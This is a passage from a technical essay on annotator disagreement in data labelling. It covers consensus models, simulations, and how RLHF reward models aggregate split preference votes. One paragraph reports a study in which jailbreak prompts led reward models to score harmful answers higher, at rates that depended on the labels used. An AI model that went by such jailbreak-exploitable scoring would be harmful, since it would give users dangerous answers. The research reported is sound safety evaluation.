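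The line between ρ and δ is less clear than it looks in the notation. Chew and colleagues describe ρ as a tendency across items, such as a strict or permissive labelling style. But their example of δ is two annotators with different thresholds for offensiveness, which sounds like a strict style and a permissive one. Their example of ρ, missing sarcasm, affects only sarcastic items. Labels can show whether a difference runs across all items or only some. To find out whether it is a belief or a failing, a team has to ask the annotator, and Chew and colleagues do rely on annotators' later judgments of their own labels.

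### Which data identify which part

Setting difficulty aside for a moment, three comparisons between labels are enough to separate the other parts, if the labels are numbers and the parts are independent of one another:

| Compare two labels from | What the two labels share |
|---|---|
| Different annotators, same item | The item's value |
| Same annotator, different items | The annotator's general tendency |
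| Same annotator, same item, different occasions | The item's value, the general tendency and the personal reading |

Suppose the total variance is 1. The covariance (how far two labels vary together) is 0.50 between two annotators' labels for the same item, 0.10 between one annotator's labels for different items, and 0.85 between one annotator's repeat labels for the same item. Differences between items account for 0.50 of the variance, and annotators' general tendencies account for 0.10. Their personal readings of particular items account for 0.85 − 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.25, and the remaining 0.15 is momentary noise. Without the repeat labels, the team would know only that personal readings and noise add up to 0.40.

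The mixed table in the 18-item example has this problem, because the annotators split two against two in a different way each time. Every annotator says yes to nine items, so they don't differ in their general tendency to say yes, and all the disagreement goes into the remainder. The six split items carry 24 labels. In a second round, the annotators would repeat all 24 if the labels were settled opinions, but only about 12 if they were tossing coins. The chance of repeating all 24 by coin toss is one in 17 million.

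An intermediate result is harder to interpret. If 18 of the 24 labels were the same in both rounds, half of the 24 might be fixed opinions and the rest coin tosses. But each annotator might instead have about an 85 percent chance of choosing one answer and a 15 percent chance of choosing the other on every item, which also produces a match three times in four. A third round could not distinguish these explanations, because all three answers would match 62.5 percent of the time under either one. The expected match rates first differ in a fourth round.

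Unlike personal readings, camps can be detected in a single round of labelling if the same annotators label many of the same items. However, a model that adds only a general tendency for each annotator will miss the camps. In the camps table, where A and B always side against C and D, such a model captures only that A and B say yes more often, and leaves most of the disagreement in the remainder. Finding the camps requires comparing the annotators' remainders across items. A's and B's are identical on every item, which independent noise would not produce. This comparison is impossible if a different group of annotators labels each item.

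The shared value μ and the difficulty β both affect everyone who labels the item, so separating them requires an answer key or another outside standard.

Chew and colleagues also propose a test that asks annotators to judge one another's work. Each judge decides whether a colleague's label for an item makes sense, and the model is:

log-odds that judge k accepts i's label for item j = constant + labeller i + judge k + item j + pair (i, k)

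Chew and colleagues interpret a task as having one shared truth if most of the variance comes from items, and individual truths if it comes from labellers and pairs. In the second case, some annotators consistently accept each other's reasoning and reject other people's.

This test can miss settled disagreement, as the mixed table shows. Suppose every label in the table is a settled opinion, and each judge accepts a label only if it matches her own. Judges then accept labels on the split items half as often as on the unanimous ones, so acceptance varies a lot between items. But every two annotators agree on 14 of 18 items, so acceptance rates are the same for every pair, except when judges rate their own labels. The test would suggest a single truth, although half the annotators firmly reject each answer on a third of the items.

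A strong pair effect is also ambiguous because, as Chew and colleagues note, two annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut, had the same training or have the same expertise. They call their test evidence for human label variation, not proof of it. They also warn that the parts can become confounded when there are few annotators, few repeats or little overlap. In their case study, the two "trials" for each label are two ways of scoring it as an error, so the trial term does not measure whether an annotator would give the same label again.

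### One truth and a table of errors for each annotator

Most annotation projects have neither repeats nor an answer key. A large family of models estimates the true labels from the annotators' votes alone. According to Xu and Jurgens, these models share a form in which each item has one hidden true label, and each annotator's label depends on that true label and on the annotator's own error pattern.

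The standard model comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the patient's "true" response. Their model gives each observer a table of error rates. For an annotator who is slow to call anything offensive, it might look like this:

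| True label | She says "offensive" | She says "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 60% | 40% |
| Not offensive | 5% | 95% |

This annotator is 12 times as likely to answer "offensive" when the comment is offensive as when it isn't, so that answer is strong evidence. Her "not offensive" is weaker evidence, because she is only about 2.4 times as likely to give that answer when the comment is inoffensive as when it is offensive. A majority vote would count both answers equally. The model can use even an annotator who always swaps the two labels, once it has estimated how often she gives each answer for each true label.

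The EM algorithm starts with a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority label. It estimates every annotator's table against that guess, uses the tables to reweight the votes and get a better guess, and then repeats both steps. Dawid and Skene call it a "slow but sure" way to find the best-fitting values.

Unlike alpha, the tables allow for systematic bias, but only as a general tendency to confuse one label with another. The model treats each error as a fresh draw from the annotator's table, independent of everyone else's errors, so it cannot represent an annotator's settled view of one item or an outlook that two annotators share.

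Under these assumptions, two solutions fit the camps table equally well, and better than any other. Either A and B are never wrong and C and D miss half of the true yeses, or C and D are never wrong and A and B say yes to half of the true noes. Which solution the model returns depends on where the loop starts. Both solutions treat one camp as biased, even though both camps may be reporting their own standards accurately.

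MACE, a later model for crowdsourced labels, represents error more simply. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, were concerned with online workers who choose bad labels to maximise their pay. In their model, an annotator either gives an item its true label or "spams", picking a label out of habit without regard to the item. Each annotator has a competence, which is the probability that she is not spamming, and a set of label preferences for when she is. With five possible labels, the model uses five numbers per annotator, compared with 20 in Dawid and Skene's table. Having fewer numbers to estimate helps when each person has labelled only a handful of items.

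With only two labels, the models differ less. MACE can describe the lenient annotator above as someone who gives the true label 55 percent of the time and otherwise mostly clicks "not offensive". If A and B's labels in the camps table are taken as the truth, MACE describes C and D as spamming half the time and always clicking "no" when they spam. It gives the same description to someone with a sincerely high threshold for offence and someone who clicks "not offensive" to finish sooner.

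### Testing whether one answer key fits

Dawid and Skene's model and MACE assume that each item has one correct answer. Cultural consensus theory, from anthropology, includes a check on that assumption. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) considers a fieldworker who doesn't know the right answers to her questions or which of her informants know them.

Boster walked Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name the manioc varieties growing there. The informants who agreed most with the group also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again. Boster concluded that agreement was a sign of knowledge.

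Romney and colleagues turn that idea into a formula. Assume that all informants share one answer key, answer independently and find all the questions equally hard. Each informant either knows the answer, with a probability called competence, or guesses. Two informants' answers match if both know the answer, and sometimes by luck. Once the calculation removes the expected luck, what remains is:

corrected agreement between two informants = competence of one × competence of the other

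Three informants are enough to estimate each one's competence without an answer key. If the corrected agreement is 0.72 between Ana and Ben, 0.54 between Ana and Cal, and 0.48 between Ben and Cal, then Ana's competence is the square root of 0.72 × 0.54 ÷ 0.48, which is 0.9. Ben's is 0.8 and Cal's is 0.6. The model then infers the answer key by giving more weight to the informants who know more.

Romney and colleagues tested this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Competence estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with competence calculated from the real answers. The model got one question wrong, about the surname of the star of *Spartacus*, because most students believed it was Burton. With four students, two strong and two weak, it still recovered 37 of the 40 answers.

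The assumption of a single answer key can be tested against the full table of corrected agreements between informants. If there is one key, one competence score per person should reproduce the whole table, apart from sampling error. Factor analysis finds the set of scores that best reproduces the table, then another set for the remaining pattern, and so on. Each set has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the pattern it accounts for. Romney and colleagues require that the first eigenvalue be several times as large as the second, and that everyone's score in the first set be positive. For the students, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71.

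Romney and colleagues then tried data with no known answers. In a Guatemalan city, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious. The first set of scores accounted for 69 percent of the variance and the second for 8 percent, so one answer key fitted well. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold medicines, the figures were 23 and 20 percent, and 11 people had negative scores. To check whether there might be two cultures, the researchers reanalysed the 12 people with positive scores separately, but those 12 did not share an answer key either. The researchers concluded that the informants had no coherent common beliefs about hot and cold medicines.

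A failed check therefore does not show why a single answer key does not fit. The annotators could be split into camps, giving purely personal opinions or guessing. Romney and colleagues exclude idiosyncratic preferences from their theory and say that such data need other models.

A common rule of thumb is that the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second should be at least 3. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports ratios from 2.62 to 10.26 for eight sets of answers about state capitals, trivia, art and skin lesions. Four fell below 3, yet a consensus model performed well on data below that threshold. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016) offer an alternative measure of fit in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*.

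Unlike alpha, the check distinguishes the two tables in the 18-item example. If each annotator counts as agreeing perfectly with themselves, the ratio is 2 for the camps table and 6 for the mixed one, so the camps table fails the rule and the mixed table passes. But the mixed table passes whether its disagreements are slips or firm opinions, because the check detects only patterns in who agrees with whom, and opinions that divide annotators differently on every item don't produce such a pattern.

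The rule can also miss camps. Suppose there are two camps of equal size, and the members of each always agree with one another. If the camps disagree on a quarter of yes-or-no items, the ratio is exactly 3, and if they disagree on fewer, they pass as one culture. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) applied the rule to panels of four AI personas, one panel for each of 20 countries. Every panel passed easily, with a median ratio of about 23 for one of the underlying models. The personas were still not unanimous on about 9 percent of that model's scenarios, and the ratio does not show whether the same personas dissented together each time.

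### Several answer keys

Later versions of the theory allow more than one key. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, assume that each informant belongs to one of several cultures, each with its own answers. For two informants, the expected correlation between their answers is then a product of three terms:

(first informant's correlation with their own key) × (second informant's correlation with theirs) × (correlation between the keys)

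If both use the same key, the last term is 1 and the formula has the same form as Romney and colleagues' product of competences. Several keys usually produce several large eigenvalues. The analyst fits the model with one culture, then two, then three, and chooses the smallest number for which data simulated from the fitted model have the same pattern of eigenvalues as the real data.

Anders and colleagues tried this on simulated answers from three cultures of 20 informants each. The model assigned all 60 to the right culture, and when set to fit four cultures, it left the fourth empty. In other simulations it recovered cultures with as few as six members, given 30 items. But they warn that the number of large eigenvalues can understate the number of cultures if one is small or if its key closely resembles another's. A minority that differs from the majority on only a few contested items would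 have a key close to the majority's, so this count could miss it.

Their model also distinguishes between informants who have different keys and those who use the scale differently. Each informant has a shift, for rating everything higher or lower, and a stretch, for favouring extreme or middling answers. If someone rates every fish in the Pacific as more radioactive than her neighbours do but ranks the fish in the same order, she shares their key. This resembles the distinction between ρ and δ, except that here a whole culture shares each departure from the common reading.

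*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) notes that machine learning researchers have so far made little use of cultural consensus theory, although annotation teams, like fieldworkers, have no answer key. One exception is *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023), which extends the model of Anders and colleagues.

### One truth per group

NUTMEG, which Ivey and colleagues built on MACE, also has several answer keys, one per group, but the team specifies each annotator's group, for instance by gender or age, instead of having the model infer it. The model assumes that each annotator either gives their own group's true label or spams. If women and men differ consistently on an item, the model can record a label for each group instead of treating the smaller group as incompetent.

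Ivey and colleagues first tested it on simulated data, where they knew the truth. They simulated 150 annotators, with about 80 percent in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels. Each item received five labels, so the average annotator labelled about 17 items. Across the simulations, the two groups held opposite views on anywhere from none to all of the items, and the average spamming rate ranged from zero to 25 percent.

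As the groups diverged, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model, MACE and two other methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels. NUTMEG recovered most labels for both groups and lost little accuracy on the majority. Raising the spam rate from zero to 25 percent lowered its accuracy on the minority by about 4 percent. NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A team that used MACE on such data might dismiss good annotators because their group saw things differently.

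NUTMEG was less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because it had less data on the minority. With five labels per item and a fifth of annotators in the minority, about a third of items get no minority label. For those items, NUTMEG infers the minority's label from other items to which the majority gave the same label. If the groups differ on half the items, the majority's label doesn't help predict the minority's, and the inference is no better than chance. NUTMEG also overestimated how often the groups disagreed when they rarely did, and underestimated it when they nearly always did.

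A second simulation varied the size of the minority, with 10 percent spam and the groups disagreeing on 20 percent of items. When the minority made up 30 percent of annotators, five labels per item were enough for 92 percent accuracy on its labels. Copying the majority's true labels would have given 80 percent accuracy, since the groups agreed on 80 percent of items. When the minority made up 10 percent of annotators, even 15 labels per item were too few to reach 92 percent. Both designs average 1.5 minority labels per item, but the smaller group is more likely to have none (21 percent of items, against 17 percent). Ivey and colleagues advise making sure that each group labels enough items instead of just buying more labels.

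Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness from annotators whose gender, age, race and education they knew. They reduced the five-point ratings to two labels, trained language models to predict each group's labels, and compared the predictions with the spread of labels from new annotators in the same groups. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave predictions closer to that spread than training on majority votes, MACE's labels or all the individual votes. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly.

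### Does NUTMEG only move the assumption?

NUTMEG can be criticized because it still assumes a single truth within each group. If two women disagree about an item, the model has to treat at least one of them as spamming.

NUTMEG can seriously misjudge individual annotators. For example, a careful annotator might sincerely disagree with her group on a fifth of the items, saying yes where the others say no about as often as the reverse. Someone who clicks at random on 40 percent of the items would also differ from the group on a fifth of them, since half of the random clicks happen to match. NUTMEG cannot tell the two apart and would give both a competence of about 0.6. The simulations cannot measure how much harm this does, because Ivey and colleagues generated the data with exactly one true answer per item for each group.

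The offensiveness data may show the problem in practice. Ivey and colleagues take the lack of improvement as a sign that the groups did not differ systematically. When they read the examples, they found a lot of subjectivity. Some annotators may label an encouraging remark as offensive because it contains vulgar language, while others may let an unkind one pass because it seems sarcastic. Such views could easily be stable without varying by gender, age, race or education, and Xu and Jurgens caution against assuming that a group's pattern describes each of its members. But the annotators labelled each remark only once, so their differences could also have been noise.

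A team could instead cluster annotators by how they label, which Ivey and colleagues suggest but did not test. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) points out that annotators may fall into "schools of thought" about how to interpret guidelines. Labelling behaviour could reveal these schools where demographics would not. Smaller and better-chosen groups make it more plausible that each group shares a single truth, but leave fewer labels to estimate it from.

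If every annotator were a group of one, NUTMEG would fit any dataset perfectly by treating each label as that annotator's own truth, and it would never detect a mistake. Its ability to detect mistakes relies on the assumption that other people in the group share the annotator's view. The alternative is to ask the same annotator to label the item again and compare her answers.

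## Simulations and trained models: what each kind of disagreement does

A classifier can learn well from labels with many random mistakes, because such mistakes don't favour any particular wrong answer. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, because a classifier can learn them, and doing so can raise its score when its developers test it on labels from the same annotators.

Reidsma and Carletta demonstrated both effects in a simulation. They were arguing against a rule of thumb that labelled data is fit for use if kappa is at least 0.8, and tolerable from 0.67. They trace the rule to a remark Krippendorff made in 1980 about content analysts, who look for correlations between two hand-coded variables. Krippendorff's remark applied only if the disagreement was random, and he advised analysts to look for structure in it. Reidsma and Carletta say that computational linguists adopted the thresholds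 but rarely followed the advice.

### Mistakes a classifier ignores and mistakes it learns

The simulation had 3,000 items, each with one feature and one true label. The feature and the label each had five possible values. In speech data, the feature might be tone of voice and the label might be what the speaker is doing, such as agreeing or asking a question. Reidsma and Carletta varied how well the feature predicted the label, in eight steps from weak to very strong. They then corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder, making 200 versions with kappas from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 corrupted labels and tested it on the other 1,000 items twice, once against the corrupted labels, which is the only test a real project can run, and once against the true ones.

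When the simulated coder made random mistakes, the network was more accurate than its measured score. Random mistakes scatter across the wrong labels, so the network could still learn the real relationship at very low kappas. But the test labels also contained mistakes, so some of the network's correct answers were counted as wrong. For example, if the network gets 90 percent of items right and the coder gets 80 percent right, with unrelated mistakes, the network's measured accuracy is only 72.5 percent.

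When the coder overused one label, the measured score could be too high. In an extreme case, the feature is unrelated to the label and all five labels are equally common. The coder mislabels one in ten of the other items as "agreement", so that label makes up 28 percent of the data. The network scores highest by always answering "agreement", which gives it a measured accuracy of 28 percent and a true accuracy of 20 percent. Two coders who both made this error, independently and at random, would still have a kappa of 0.82.

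When the relationship between the feature and the label is strong, the network can learn that instead of the coder's habit. If the feature determined the label exactly, a network trained on the same coder's work would learn the true labels, and its measured accuracy of 92 percent would be too low. The network would learn the habit only if the habit were much stronger, which would also make kappa much lower. In Reidsma and Carletta's results, measured scores became too high below a kappa of about 0.55 when the relationship was very strong. With moderate and strong relationships, this happened at kappas that researchers commonly tolerate, and with a weak one it could happen even above 0.8. Using alpha instead of kappa, or changing the amount of data, made little difference. A team can't look up the right threshold for its own data, because the threshold depends on the strength of the relationship,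 which the team is training the classifier to find out.

### Looking for patterns in the disputed items

Reidsma and Carletta propose a check for systematic disagreement that needs no answer key. It uses only the items on which two coders disagree and tests whether one coder's label predicts the other's. If one coder tends to label rhetorical questions as yes-or-no questions and the other labels them correctly, that pair of labels will recur among the disputed items.

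Two coders' labels for a disputed item always differ, so the check can find an association even when the disagreement is random. With only two labels, one coder's "yes" always goes with the other's "no", so the association is perfect whatever caused the disagreement. Even with five equally common labels, random disagreement produces an association of 0.25 on Cramér's phi, which runs from 0 to 1. Reidsma and Carletta's "very strong" relationship measured 0.45 on the same scale. An ordinary test would wrongly indicate systematic disagreement, so the analyst needs one that accounts for matching labels being impossible.

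Reidsma and Carletta point out that finding no association doesn't rule out a pattern. There may be too few items with two labels to reveal one. A pattern may also depend on the wording of the items without showing up in how the labels pair, and a mistake that both coders always make produces no disputed items. In complicated cases, Reidsma and Carletta recommend simulating the kind and amount of disagreement a team suspects and seeing how it affects the classifier.

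A simulation of this kind cannot show whether a classifier should learn a pattern. Like the simulations that tested NUTMEG, it starts from true labels that its designers chose, so any label that differs from them is an error. If a classifier learns from A and B that sarcasm is offensive, C and D will think it has learned something wrong, and there are no true labels to show who is right. A simulation also cannot show how common each kind of disagreement is among real annotators.

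### Scoring a classifier against each annotator

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) replaced the single true label with each annotator's "primary label", the one she would choose most often if she labelled the item many times with no memory of her earlier answers. Their method estimates how common each primary label is, then calculates how many annotators would agree with the classifier's decision.

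The estimate starts from repeat labels. Suppose an annotator departs from her primary label with probability p each time. Her two answers to a yes-or-no question will differ if exactly one of them is a departure:

rate of self-disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

Gordon and colleagues used a dataset from Google's Jigsaw unit, in which people labelled 1.8 million online comments as toxic or not and gave about 100,000 repeat labels. On comments that 55 to 60 percent of annotators called toxic, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time, which makes p about 0.18. A second formula then removes the departures:

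share with this primary label = (observed share − p) ÷ (1 − 2p)

Correcting for random departures turns a 60/40 split into about 65/35, since they make a split look more even than it is. Gordon and colleagues' worked example gives 54 and 28 percent, which doesn't follow from their formula. If p is as large as the minority's share, the correction removes the minority, and the result is the same as a majority vote.

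They first applied the method to an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority's label. Such a classifier gets a perfect score on a conventional test.

| Task | Score against individual labels | Score against estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (ROC AUC) | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles (accuracy) | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content (accuracy) | 79.1% | 79.5% |
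| Meaning of a word in context (accuracy) | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Objects in images (accuracy) | 90.1% | 91.1% |

ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Removing the estimated slips recovers only about an eighth of what the imaginary classifier loses on toxic comments. Under this method, the rest counts as lasting disagreement between annotators. A real toxicity classifier's ROC AUC fell from 0.973 on the conventional test to 0.726, nearly the same as the imaginary classifier's score. The share of toxic comments it found fell from 83 to 50 percent.

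Three of the five datasets had no repeat labels, so Gordon and colleagues predicted each annotator's labels from those of annotators with similar patterns and used the prediction error as p. They acknowledge that this method handles stable but unusual opinions badly, because other annotators' labels don't help to predict them. On adult content, where both methods were possible, the average p was 0.226 from prediction and 0.054 from repeat labels. The corrected scores for credibility, word meanings and images are therefore less certain.

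Gordon and colleagues checked the method on 2,662 cases in which one annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times, taking the most frequent answer as the primary label. The correction closed 27 percent of the gap between measured accuracy and accuracy on those primary labels, and 36 percent of the gap for ROC AUC. A primary label can still be wrong if the annotator misreads the comment the same way each time. Gordon and colleagues also concede that an annotator who wavers might be content with either decision, in which case the corrected score is too low.

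### Agreement is not a ceiling

Some systems have scored above human agreement, although many researchers believe that a classifier cannot agree with annotators more than annotators agree with one another. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, found this claim in papers by prominent researchers, but neither they nor a professional search service could find a source that established it. They found 20 such systems in six papers. Those papers came from a search for counterexamples, so they don't show how often systems exceed human agreement.

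A classifier can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, because both annotators make mistakes, whereas the classifier can learn to give the usual answer every time. Suppose two annotators each give the usual answer to a yes-or-no question 80 percent of the time, independently. They will agree with each other 68 percent of the time, but a classifier that always gives the usual answer will agree with each of them 80 percent of the time.

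Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who labelled separate halves of a model's training set. In the simplest version, the annotators had the same standards and differed only through noise. Kappa was 0.16 between the annotators and about 0.35 between the model and an annotator. Richie and colleagues then gave one annotator a lower threshold for saying yes. The model's advantage grew, because it learned a compromise closer to each annotator than they were to each other. In 46 of 54 combinations of settings, the model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. The exceptions were mostly cases where the annotators relied heavily on information the model didn't have, especially if the model's own answers were noisy.

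A model can therefore agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, whether the annotators are careless or follow different standards. In the 18-item example, pairs of annotators agree on 78 percent of items on average. A classifier that gives the unanimous answer on the twelve undisputed items and either answer on the six split ones matches the annotators 83 percent of the time. No classifier that gives one answer per item could do better, in the camps dataset or the mixed one. The ceiling on matching individual labels is the average share of annotators in the majority, and Gordon and colleagues' imaginary classifier is based on the same quantity. If a team scores its classifier against majority labels instead, the ceiling is 100 percent.

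Low agreement is still a warning sign. Boguslav and Cohen found that systems tended to score higher on tasks where people agreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.51 across all the systems they examined.

### How preference votes become a score

Developers of AI assistants collect a different kind of label. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and choose the answer they prefer. A reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and the developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

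The standard reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

probability that an annotator prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 60 percent of annotators choose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether every annotator wavers and chooses A six times in ten, or 60 percent always choose A and 40 percent always choose B. Like alpha, the formula depends only on the number of votes for each answer. An assistant that maximises the score will give answer A either way. That does little harm if everyone was wavering, but if there are two camps, 40 percent of people get the answer they would always reject. Many teams take a majority vote before training, which makes a 60/40 split indistinguishable from a unanimous choice.

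Annotators can also split because they have no preference but have to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) analyses how much can be learned from anonymous forced choices, repeat choices by the same annotator, and choices with an option to abstain. It proves that forced choices alone cannot support decisions that depend on what a disagreement means. It also cautions that a persistent disagreement does not always reflect a meaningful difference in values.

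### What the score adds up

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied hidden context, their term for anything that affects annotators' choices but that the reward model doesn't see, such as an annotator's identity. They proved that if annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that uses each answer's average rate of winning against the others. With more than two answers, this ranking can differ from the majority's preference.

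Suppose 55 percent of annotators rank three answers X, M, Y, from best to worst, and the other 45 percent rank them M, Y, X. X wins 55 percent of its comparisons with each rival. M wins only 45 percent against X but always beats Y, so its average win rate is 72.5 percent. The reward model gives M the highest score, although most annotators prefer X to M. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as favouring compromise answers over polarising ones. Without Y in the comparisons, X would have scored highest. When annotators persistently disagree about two answers, which one scores higher therefore depends partly on the other answers the developers included.

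Random disagreement does less harm here too. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if hidden context acts on every answer like independent noise from the same reasonably well-behaved distribution, the model ranks the answers by their average value to people. Without that condition, no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons, however many there are, because comparisons record which answer each person prefers but not how much it matters to them. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about grants for low-income students, and they outvote the few for whom the information matters a great deal.

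An experiment with real labels showed that hidden context can affect safety. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and a model trained on both sets of labels had no information about which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7 percent of the prompts. The figure was 52.4 percent for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1 percent for one trained on both.

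Their remedy was a reward model that estimates a range of values for each answer. One version estimates an average and a variance, and another estimates the probability of each of several values. The share of variation explained by the answers was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the mixture, so the conflict was detectable without giving the model any information about the two instructions. Judging answers by the low end of their range cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4 percent in the second version, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

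This disagreement was systematic by design, since the annotators had different instructions. In an ordinary dataset, the explained share would not distinguish random from systematic disagreement, because Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context to include both momentary noise and differences between people.

### Why people choose different answers

In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied what annotators disagree about, using the individual votes behind two large datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They kept the pairs on which annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. These made up 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. The most common was length, which played a part in 38 percent of the disagreements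 in one dataset and 44 percent in the other. Format, unclear prompts and taste were also common, and some annotators disagreed about whether the assistant should have refused. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements came from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. All ten categories describe something about the prompt or the answers, such as a factual error that one annotator missed, and none covers annotators who clicked carelessly or had no real preference. Two answers usually differ in length or format, so a reader can nearly always find a plausible reason for a disagreement. Zhang and colleagues did not ask the annotators whether they would choose the same way again.

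Later work suggests that some of the disagreement is indecision. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had three people judge each of 1,000 pairs of answers, with the text blurred except where they pointed the mouse. Alpha was only 0.25. Annotators who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers, and they read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315). These differences are small, and a person with firm views may also read slowly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that preference labels range from stable preferences to answers with no preference behind them, and that developers need to know where a label falls in that range before deciding how to combine it with others.

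Forcing people to choose one answer can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three answers to a prompt, with three people judging each of the 107 prompts. For 79 percent of prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. However, participants accepted 65 percent of all the answers, and random acceptance at that rate would have produced two or more majority-approved answers for about 80 percent of prompts. The 79 percent figure therefore shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but it is not evidence that they share coherent interpretations. For that, Chua and colleagues rely on participants' written reasons.

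Some researchers still treat minority votes mainly as noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that noise affects nearly half the labels in some preference datasets, though it acknowledges that preferences are subjective. The estimate comes from software that flags labels to which a model assigns low probability. A model without information about who cast each vote can assign low probability to the votes of a consistent minority, so the estimate may include many sincere preferences.

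### What reward models learn from a split

In theory, a Bradley-Terry model trained on every individual vote should give divided pairs a smaller score gap than unanimous ones, but Zhang and colleagues found that it did not do so reliably on unseen pairs. They tested whether a small gap could identify the pairs on which annotators were strongly divided. Models trained on individual votes and models trained on majority labels all scored between 0.44 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. This may be partly because answers that everyone considers equally good also have a small gap, so a small gap does not distinguish ties from conflicts.

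AI systems that judge other systems' answers had a similar problem. On MultiPref, an AI judge picked a winner for 74 percent of the pairs that divided annotators and 73 percent of the pairs on which they agreed. When people disagreed about whether an assistant should comply with a request or refuse, the judge preferred compliance 68 percent of the time and refusal 18 percent, so a developer who deliberately chose a cautious policy would lose points.

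Reward models that estimate a range did better. Zhang and colleagues' version of the average-and-variance model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 at finding divided pairs, and it predicted which answer people preferred as well as Bradley-Terry did. Siththaranjan and colleagues' training method scored 0.55 and 0.57, and predicted preferences much less well. It learned only from which answer won, while Zhang and colleagues also used ties and whether each preference was slight or strong.

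In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) identified a more basic weakness in average-and-variance models. The model predicts the same choices if every average score and standard deviation is multiplied by ten. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether annotators' opinions of an answer vary a little or a lot in absolute terms. Siththaranjan and colleagues' explained share avoids this problem because it is a ratio, so the factor cancels out.

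Fang and colleagues set the scale by adding two yes-or-no judgments about individual answers, such as whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is good. If the thresholds for these are 0 and 1, and 84 percent of judgments put an answer above the first and 50 percent above the second, then a bell curve fitting those judgments must have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. The method outperformed earlier ones on four datasets with divided preferences. But the extra judgments came from other reward models and AI judges, so they are not direct evidence of how much people's opinions vary. Even a correct variance would combine each person's wavering with lasting disagreement between people.

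Recording who made each choice is one way to separate random from systematic disagreement. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that a single reward function cannot represent a population with several types of user, and develops a training method for data that pairs each choice with another by the same person. Such pairs can reveal a consistent taste, such as a preference for short answers, but not whether the person would make the same choice about the same prompt again.

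## Studies that ask the same annotators again

Giving the same annotators the same items again is the most direct way to find out whether a disagreement would recur. The second round shows how often annotators contradict themselves, a baseline for judging how often they contradict one another.

Suppose one annotator would call a comment offensive nine times in ten and another would do so six times in ten. If a team asks twice, the first contradicts herself 18 percent of the time and the second 48 percent, an average of 33 percent. They contradict each other 42 percent of the time. The extra 9 points come from the lasting difference between them. The same sum works for any yes-or-no question:

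disagreement between two annotators = their average disagreement with themselves + (difference between their chances of saying yes)²

Here the last term, which measures systematic disagreement, is (0.9 − 0.6)², or 0.09. The annotators' average disagreement with themselves measures random disagreement. The formula holds only if annotators answer afresh the second time and have the same tendencies as before. A similar formula covers questions with more than two labels.

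### The stability grid

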